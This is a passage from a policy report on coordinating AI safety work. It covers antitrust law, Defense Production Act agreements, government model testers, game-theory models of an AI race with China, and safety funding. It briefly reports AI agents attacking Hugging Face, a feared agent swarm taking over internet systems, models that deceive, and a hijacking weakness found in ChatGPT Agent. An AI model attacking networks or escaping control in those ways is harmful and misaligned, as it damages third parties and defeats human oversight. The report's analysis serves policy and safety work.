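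Companies that lose a private antitrust suit pay three times the damages. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. They say the accord may raise similar concerns because the signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force may reassure the companies about his own agency, but he can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

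Frazier and Rozenshtein want to use the Defense Production Act to solve this. Under section 708 of the act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence. The companies draft the agreement in meetings chaired by officials, who keep a full transcript. The attorney general must consult the Federal Trade Commission's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Participants then have a legal defence for conduct that they can prove falls within the agreement.

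These safeguards take time. In 2020, the federal emergency agency, FEMA, used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Its agreement took effect in August, five months after Trump declared a national emergency. At that pace, AI companies that found a dangerous capability in January could wait until June for legal protection. The government would therefore need to negotiate an agreement in advance and specify which test results would activate it.

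Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter for defence, and wilful refusal is a crime. Frazier and Rozenshtein's proposed quarterly survey of unreleased models would use this power. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act to require reports on the largest training runs, but President Trump later revoked the order. Unlike section 708, which is permanent, section 705 lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

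The survey would create a single government file describing the unreleased models of every leading laboratory. A spy now has to get into each company separately, but could learn a good deal about all of them from that file. The survey should therefore cover what a model can do, but not how its developer trained it.

Coordination also tends to favour large companies. A hypothetical $5 million audit would hardly matter to OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Established laboratories that write the standards may choose ones they already meet. With early access, a bank on the list of trusted partners can repair its systems weeks before a smaller competitor. In its June order, the White House tried to address this by asking agencies to make cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

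### The law on sharing warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the government. It does not allow them to fix prices or divide up a market, and it would not cover an agreement to delay a model.

The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods through government funding bills. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. As of 3 December, Congress had no funding deal. Party leaders expect another short-term funding bill, and the White House has suggested one that could last until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. DiMolfetta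 (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to use the annual defence bill to renew the protections until 2035.

A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he first wants a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

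The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such warnings, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though he suspects the uncertainty has discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. He thinks the existing definitions may cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add subjects such as distillation attacks.

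His suggestion would help with copyists who switch to another American model when one developer bans them. A network of fake accounts is not obviously a cyberattack. If the law clearly covered such networks, Anthropic could send OpenAI the details of one within hours, without first asking its lawyers whether it may share them with a competitor.

Reports of accidents need legal protection too. On 12 November, the Super Intelligence Force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Developers had disclosed some of the year's incidents weeks or months late, a few only after independent researchers had found them. Legal protection would encourage earlier reports, but it should not cover the original failure, because a careless company could then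 escape a lawsuit from its victims by telling the government first.

### Two government testers

Government testers can speed up repairs when a developer cooperates. In 2025, CAISI found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes faults, repairs and a date, which is more than most evaluations produce.

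The two bodies have similar legal powers and different resources.

| | CAISI (United States) | UK AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Access to closed models | By voluntary agreement with developers | By voluntary agreement with developers |
| Staff | Recent departures and no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count |
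| Published results | Detailed reports, mostly on Chinese models, until summer 2026 | Test results, research and free testing software |
| Main threat to independence | Closeness to the White House | Ministers who set its priorities and court the companies it tests |

When access to models is voluntary, government testers in Britain and the United States may get less than they expect. Leading developers promised Britain early access to their models in 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet provided it. Access has improved since then, but neither country's testing institute can require access to a model's internals or choose how long it has for a test.

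The Associated Press found in November that CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

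Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs because its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it cited the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

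The vacancy and the halt in publication are easy to verify, but the account of the reporting arrangement comes from two unnamed people. Nobody has shown that the White House changed or suppressed a finding. The reports could have stopped because the centre lacked staff or a director to approve them. Even without interference, buyers can't easily trust a tester that reports informally to superiors who want American companies to win. A foreign government would find CAISI's reports on Chinese models more convincing if the centre published the faults of American models as readily.

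Britain's institute also lacks legal independence because it is part of a ministry. In 2025, ministers changed "safety" to "security" in its name and narrowed its focus. The government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. The institute's advantage is that it has steadier staffing and publishes regularly, but a future minister could end both.

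Congress could protect CAISI without making it a regulator. Congress could give the director a fixed term, allow the president to end it early only for a stated reason, and require the centre to publish each evaluation within 60 days or tell Congress why it hasn't. A short classified annex could hold details that would help an attacker. These rules would not delay any model, because they govern what happens after a test.

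CAISI also needs a clearer job. In the June order, the White House gave the classified cyber tests to the NSA and mentioned CAISI's parent institute but not CAISI itself. The Commerce Department declined to explain this, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The NSA is well placed to judge whether a model could break into a power company, because it knows how real attackers work and can keep the results secret. But hospitals and banks can't see classified scores, and they also need to know how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work.

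Nobody has a standard way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. They would miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the passenger's card details to a stranger. CAISI could develop public tests that examine every step an agent takes, while the NSA handles the secret tests.

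## Allow for what rival nations do

None of these arrangements would bind a Chinese developer, so whoever votes for them must ask whether safety work is still worthwhile if a rival skips it. Economists and philosophers have studied this question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show which facts the answer depends on, but they can't predict what China will do.

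### A race in which safety only costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that later authors still build on. Several teams race to build the first AI, which will be powerful enough to transform the world. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is

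score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must make a safety effort lower than the leader's by Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up overtakes if the first number is larger, so the most safety the leader can choose and still win is

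s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the leader can afford exactly as much safety as it has lead. If enmity is half as strong, it can afford twice as much, because the runner-up would sooner lose to a safe winner than win with a dangerous AI.

The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table shows the model's results for capabilities between 0 and 1, with full enmity.

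| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information raises the danger. This happens because a team that knows it is weak cuts its safety effort to compensate, while even the strongest possible team makes no more safety effort than it would have made without knowing its strength. But among less hostile teams, knowing about the others can help. With two teams and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both, because a team with a clear lead can then see that it can be safe without losing that lead.

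American officials watch the gap with China closely. Sacks's "every month counts" matches how a hostile leader with a small, known lead would reason in this model. Such a leader would cut its safety effort by two-thirds if it learned that its rival was two months behind instead of six. Unlike the model, the real contest has no single finish so far, and countries can change their minds along the way.

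### If safety work returns some capability

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety work never makes a team more capable. The following extension is this report's own and changes only that assumption. Let each unit of safety effort return k units of capability:

score = c − s + ks = c − (1 − k)s

Safety work slows a nation down when k is below 1, has no net effect on its progress when k is 1, and speeds it up when k is above 1. For example, a leader might be 6.5 months ahead and spend four months' worth of effort on safety while its rival spends none.

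| k | Lead left after four months' effort | Effort at which the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| 0.8 | 5.7 months | 32.5 months |
| 1 | 6.5 months | Never |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | Never |

Safety work can help the leading nation even if its rival skips it. When k is above 1, a rival that skips safety work falls further behind. When k is below 1, the leading nation gives up some of its lead by doing safety work, and a small change in k greatly changes how much it can do and still stay ahead.

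Nobody has measured k for any programme, but the evidence so far suggests rough ranges. An agreement to withhold a dangerous model returns almost no capability, and neither does a long review before release, unless it prevents a failure that would have caused a longer delay. Interpretability research has returned a little of the effort put into it, for example by exposing faulty training data, so its k is probably between 0 and 1. Careful safety training has a k close to 1, because it leaves most test scores roughly unchanged. Configuring a test network correctly takes so little time that its k probably exceeds 1 if it prevents even one pause like those of 2026.

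The best historical case above 1 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. Defences against copying may also belong here, since slowing the follower has the same effect on the gap as speeding up the leader.

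### What newer models change

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the usual case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. Each number shows how well one country does, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

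A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon adds the harm from an AGI that escapes control. In Tan's summary, mutual restraint becomes stable once that harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. Using the numbers above, suppose each country that races inflicts an expected loss, d, on both countries. If d is less than 1, both still race. If it is between 1 and 2, each country does what it expects the other to do. If it is above 2, each holds back regardless of what the other does. Research that showed both governments how large d is could therefore change what they do, even if neither became more generous.

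Tan objects that countries in the RAND study choose before the race begins. If the rival is already racing, he argues, a country that waits will suffer the disaster anyway. The harm lowers the payoffs for waiting and deploying equally, so it cancels out. A worse disaster even widens the range of conditions in which a country would deploy an AI at an expected loss.

Tan's result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the runner-up gets almost nothing, which is doubtful in a contest where followers have matched each model within months. The second is that a country's own restraint does not reduce the risk, which is false if two careless projects are more dangerous than one. As remedies, he proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize.

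*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a full stop to top speed. A safety threshold rises as safety research advances. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk grows as that firm moves further above the threshold, but at a decreasing rate.

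The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can sustain a slower pace, and racing at full speed is no longer stable. At levels in between, both outcomes are stable, so the result can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. When tied firms agree to go slowly, they pause if they are only a little above the threshold. If they are far above it, they keep racing because going further adds little risk, so restraint is easier to establish early.

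Faster safety progress also favours pacing in this model. If the same is true between nations, safety research can make a rival more willing to slow down, a benefit that k does not include.

Hidden capabilities, on the other hand, make pacing harder to sustain, because firms that can watch and respond to each other use information to notice when a rival speeds up. This seems to contradict the finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn.

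In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race between three laboratories in one country. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes two starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: at full speed, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

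Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the others bear the rest, but it keeps the whole benefit of a head start. Gan calculates how much an extra month would have to reduce the total hazard before a racing laboratory accepted the delay:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories could gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, since none would fall behind the others.

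| What the laboratories do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, devoting more computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe even without a speed limit. If every laboratory raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, that chance would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

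The laboratories in Gan's model have no foreign rival, so a government can't apply the results directly. The unlimited rule adds 51 months, nearly eight times the American lead over China, and the limited one adds almost twice that lead. The model's starting figures are also judgements rather than measurements. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would cut it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The unlimited rule also leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is a reason not to take the model literally.

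### Whether racing weakens safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing harms even the likely winner. One reason they give is that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed, since a country in a hurry gives researchers less time and is more willing to trade safety for speed. They cite reports that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, failed to deliver it, and disbanded the team in 2024.

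They also describe the best reply to their own argument, which is that slowing AI down may slow safety research too, because safety researchers need advanced models both to study and to use as assistants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that this was true in the past. He compares studying dangers such as deception and cyberattacks in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models can deceive people and attack computers, and he thinks researchers could learn from them for a long time without newer ones.

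The disagreement is about whether safety research advances with time or with each new model. Gan assumes it advances with time, and in his calibration a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

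Some recent work supports the view that researchers can make progress without newer models. Nanda could check the Jacobian lens on an openly available Chinese model, and DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders came from a small model. But nobody could have studied how hundreds of agents join in an attack before agents were able to do it. A slower pace would therefore probably help more with faults researchers already know about than with faults that will appear only in stronger models.

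### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help substantially in building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

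He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep developing models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps. First, evaluators would get employee-like access to each company, which Anthropic has already promised. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

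He thinks that without that last step, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects tied to China's Communist Party would overtake them. The first model gives the same limit at full enmity, s = Δ. This limit explains why he also wants to make the lead as large as possible.

Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the measured American lead over China is only about six and a half months. American companies could not gain a full year by slowing down until China caught up, so the plan needs a larger lead, slower Chinese progress, or both.

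President Trump objected that the United States can't afford to lose its lead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Their objection is strongest if the first country to reach some level of AI gains permanent control over the others, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. If a country can survive coming second, it has to weigh the danger of losing the lead against the danger of an accident.

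Beijing also rejected the proposal. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's plan tries to keep China as far behind as possible until the last step, which asks for China's cooperation. Singer thinks Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

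Leicht sees a problem among American companies. They haven't agreed whether a paced laboratory would limit its models' abilities, its computing power or something else. Not all of them support pacing, and he thinks the risk would remain almost as high if even one major developer refused.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, worries that Amodei's condition can never be met. She argues that no lead will feel large enough because Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China, such as its supposed advantage in data. She disputes that advantage, saying that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that Chinese companies rarely share data with each other. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. Congress could guard against this by writing down in advance how large a lead would justify slowing down and who would measure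 it.

Other analysts think that slowing down would reduce the lead less than Amodei assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream, because they copy American models' answers, adopt methods that Americans have already proved and buy training data after its price has fallen. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese laboratories would have about six months' less new material to follow, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, by about three and a quarter months each time computing power was halved, on the estimates used earlier.

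This argument holds only for limited delays. If following the leader is worth about six and a half months to China, the United States could delay by that long and lose little of its lead. After that, China would be advancing on its own computing power, and each further month of delay would shorten the lead by about a month. The newsletter's author thinks the benefit of following is larger, and also adds about two months to the lead to account for models that American companies use only internally. Neither figure is well established.

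Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts more weight on computing power than on months of research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that advantage works like having more researchers and faster experiments. At the same conversion rate, a nine-to-one advantage equals about ten months. The case for slowing down would be weaker if China pooled its chips while American companies could not, or if export controls failed. Parrack considers both possibilities, and Congress has some influence over whether export controls hold.

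### Whether China is racing, and what it spends on safety

These arguments assume that China would press ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win such a race could start one. They warn that a rival could win the race, that it could trigger a war, and that people could lose control of the AI.

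Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that American companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, partly to avoid regulation. That motive is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't prove the claims wrong. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

The state leads AI safety research in China. According to another ChinaTalk article, the largest institutions doing this research are government bodies or have government backing, and none of them works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with about one in ten of the papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also builds its own models. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes national AI safety standards.

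The laboratory's guiding principle, which it calls the AI-45° Law, is that safety and capability should rise together, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. This amounts to seeking safety work with a k of at least 1. The laboratory's SafeWork-R1 experiments showed that a model can become safer without losing much ability, which supports a k near 1 but not above it.

Independent safety research in China has very little money. A 2016 law puts Chinese charities under Communist Party leadership, and another from the same year requires foreign charities to register an office or work through an approved partner. In the years after the second law, many Chinese non-profits that had received 80–90% of their money from abroad came to receive that share from Chinese donors, who prefer established causes such as health and education. In 2023, Chinese charities received $21 billion,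 compared with $557 billion in the United States. A ChinaTalk article estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of institutes such as CAISI, opened in February 2025 without its own budget or staff. It is a network of people who work at universities and state institutes. It can represent China at a conference, but it has no testers to examine a new model within days.

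China's national plans address AI safety as well as growth. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for the use of AI throughout the economy. It also called for better AI laws and ethical standards, and listed AI among the new fields in which China should strengthen national security. The recommendations show that officials take safety seriously, but they don't set an amount to spend on safety research.

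### Free-riding in both directions

China also does safety work. Its government requires security assessments, its laboratories publish safety research, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. But Kimi K3 did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks. Basic safety training takes only minutes on a few chips, so a company that leaves out such safeguards probably doesn't want them.

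A rival can also use the leader's safety research without paying for it. If the rival copies a share, f, of the capability that the work returns, the leader's gain in months is

gain = s × [k(1 − f) − 1]

Suppose k is 1.5 and the leader spends four months' worth of effort. If the rival copies nothing, the lead grows by two months. If it copies half, the lead shrinks by one month, although both countries now have better models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an extreme case of copying, since developers everywhere adopted it.

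Free-riding matters least for work that doesn't make models more capable. When k is zero, f drops out of the formula, and a country loses nothing more by publishing. The United States could therefore share tests for dangerous abilities, or lessons from accidents, with little effect on its lead, as long as it removed details that would help an attacker. It would also be safer if China used them, because an escaped Chinese agent could attack American networks too. Sharing needs more caution when a method also makes models more capable, as Shanghai AI Lab's principle suggests many of the best methods will.

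Americans can free-ride too, for example on the published Chinese remedies for lost reasoning ability.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about shared dangers. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

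An incident channel is a much smaller step than an agreement to slow down, but it could keep one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It could also give each side evidence of how dangerous the other's AI systems are. That evidence matters if the countries are in the middle range of the models above, where each would hold back if it expected the other to.

Limits on speed would require each side to check what the other's laboratories do with their chips. Singer says the science of such checks is at an early stage. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Research on these checks would help the United States even if the talks failed, because American companies need the same tools to check each other.

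The channel also needs someone at each end who can recognise an incident. Washington would have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing about the July attack until OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

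## Decide how much public money the work deserves

Recognising an incident takes trained staff, and the American government pays for few of them. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, Associated Press reported in November 2026. OpenAI, whose models CAISI has tested, is among those asking policymakers to give it more money.

### What governments and companies spend

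Federal spending on AI research of every kind is far larger. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. That is about a fifth of the $16 billion that the National Security Commission on AI had recommended for that year. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited a tenth of the recommended level, but that figure compares 2025 spending with the $32 billion target for 2026.

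| Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Government testing and standards |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | Government testing and research |
| AI Forge | $40 million, period not stated | University research on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Federal non-defence AI research | About $3.3 billion (fiscal 2025) | All subjects, from medicine to robotics |
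| American private investment in AI | Over $109 billion (2024) | Mostly products and capability |

These rows overlap and leave gaps. The National Science Foundation's share of AI Forge is non-defence research, so adding the whole programme to a later year's federal total would count that share twice. DARPA's share is defence money, which the total excludes. The table omits the NSA's classified tests of cyber skills, so the United States may spend more on testing than a comparison of CAISI with UK AISI suggests.

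Few sources show how much of the $3.3 billion goes to safety work. *Trust Issues*, an older Federation of American Scientists analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI funding, found that about 6% a year went to robustness and 2% to interpretability. If every civilian agency divided its money that way, the two fields would receive about $260 million. That is a rough guess, because other agencies have different priorities and one grant can cover both fields.

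The 23,000-to-one ratio of private investment to NAIRR funding needs similar care. If private investment were $109 billion, that ratio would mean NAIRR gets less than $5 million a year, so the calculation probably uses a broader or later count of private money, such as one that includes data centres. The calculation may also leave out the computing power that companies donate to NAIRR.

Estimates of the world's spending on AI safety differ even more. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) puts it at just over $100 million in 2024 (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). But CAISI and UK AISI together now receive about $90 million, and the ChinaTalk estimate mentioned earlier has Western donors alone giving $250 million to $600 million a year, so the $100 million figure must leave out a good deal.

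The largest gap is the laboratories' own spending, which outsiders don't know. If American companies devoted 1% of $109 billion to safety work, they would spend $1.1 billion, more than ten times the forum post's total for the world. Even a company that wanted to publish its figure would have to decide what to count. Training a model on people's ratings makes it both safer and more pleasant to use, so the company could count the same salary as safety or product development. Congress could get comparable figures by asking each company for staff numbers and computing hours in a few fixed categories.

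### Whether companies spend too little

A small public budget is a problem only if companies leave valuable work undone. They have a reason to do so when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents an expected $50 million of damage, a tenth of which would fall on the company. The company would be spending $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard, even though society as a whole would gain $40 million.

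Jackson describes a related problem that scholars studied after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company may hesitate to pay for protection if another company's carelessness can still bring it down. Suppose ten companies share a system, and each has a 5% chance per year of causing a failure that hits all of them. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 40%. If one company makes its own part perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 37%, but if all ten do so, it falls to zero.

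A laboratory also falls behind its competitors if it alone spends on this work. In Gan's model, described earlier, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by far more than would be needed under a common rule. A company that publishes a method for finding faults can't charge competitors for using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the resulting shortage of research a market failure and considers charitable funding too limited to correct it.

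Companies nevertheless have their own reasons to spend on this work. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market drives customers away. If so, careless developers would lose sales even without public spending. Victims can also sue, insurers can charge risky companies more, and a laboratory whose model weights are stolen loses an expensive product. These pressures are strongest when buyers notice a fault and can tell who is responsible.

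Neither condition is reliable yet. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many buyers are therefore poorly placed to reward suppliers of safer agents. Insurers may also struggle to price accidents that have few precedents, as they did with terrorism after 2001.

Public research is one remedy, but CNAS (2026) prefers to change market incentives so that companies bear more of the costs and receive more of the benefits of safety and security. Clearer liability, for instance, costs taxpayers little and makes companies pay for ordinary precautions. But it does less to produce knowledge that everyone can use, such as a public test for agents or an experiment showing that a popular tool doesn't work. Public money is most useful for producing that knowledge and for testing foreign models, since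 American developers have little reason to test them for their competitors' customers.

A grant can also pay for work a company would have done anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to medical research, where federal funding raised the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. AI differs because private laboratories already employ many of the few people who can do the work. A grant that only moves a researcher from a company to a university raises spending but may not increase the amount of research.

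### What $10 billion would have to achieve

RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) uses break-even analysis to examine whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). In an October 2025 report, RAND applies similar logic to measures for preventing and responding to AI accidents.

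Break-even analysis begins with the cost of a programme and works out how much good it must do to repay that cost. This suits AI, because nobody can estimate the chance of a major accident well, but people can often judge whether a required improvement is believable. If a programme costs C and an accident would cause losses of H, the programme must reduce the accident's probability by

Δp = C / H

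The table applies this to a programme of $10 billion. The loss figures are illustrative and are not RAND's.

| Loss from one accident | Reduction needed in its probability | If companies would have done half the work anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Must prevent two accidents | Must prevent four |
| $50 billion | 20 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
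| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point | 2 percentage points |

The first row has a real counterpart in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. Jackson cites estimates that the outage cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. An ordinary programming error caused it, but an AI agent with access to many companies' systems could do similar damage. A $10 billion programme that prevented only one such accident would lose money, but it could repay its cost if it also made a trillion-dollar accident slightly less likely.

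The programme could also pay for itself by speeding adoption. Suppose AI eventually adds 1% to American output, or about $310 billion a year. Bringing that gain forward by 12 days would be worth $10 billion. If the research affected only a tenth of AI's uses, such as those in hospitals and power grids, it would have to bring their gains forward by about four months to be worth the same amount.

The effect on adoption is still a hypothesis, so the twelve-day figure may mislead because it sounds easy to reach. A budget officer should give more weight to the accident figures until a trial like those described earlier shows faster adoption. Both calculations also assume that the research succeeds. If it has a one-in-five chance of success, the benefits must be five times as large to justify the same spending.

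### Jones's estimate from catastrophic risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums by counting lives. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers place on saving one life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, the country could justify spending about 5% of its output every year to remove it.

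He checks this against the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts, he writes, consider the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at least as large. The later book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, gives the period as "the next decade or two", which would mean a lower risk in each year. The comparison is also imperfect because much of the pandemic's cost came from people staying at home, not from a budget that a government had approved.

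Jones then built a model in which the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending vary. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of output a year was justified, even if the lives of future generations counted for nothing. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he works. In some cases, the justified spending exceeds 20% of output. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he told the school, but he is sure it is much larger than current spending. A column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, puts current spending at 0.03% of what he says could be justified.

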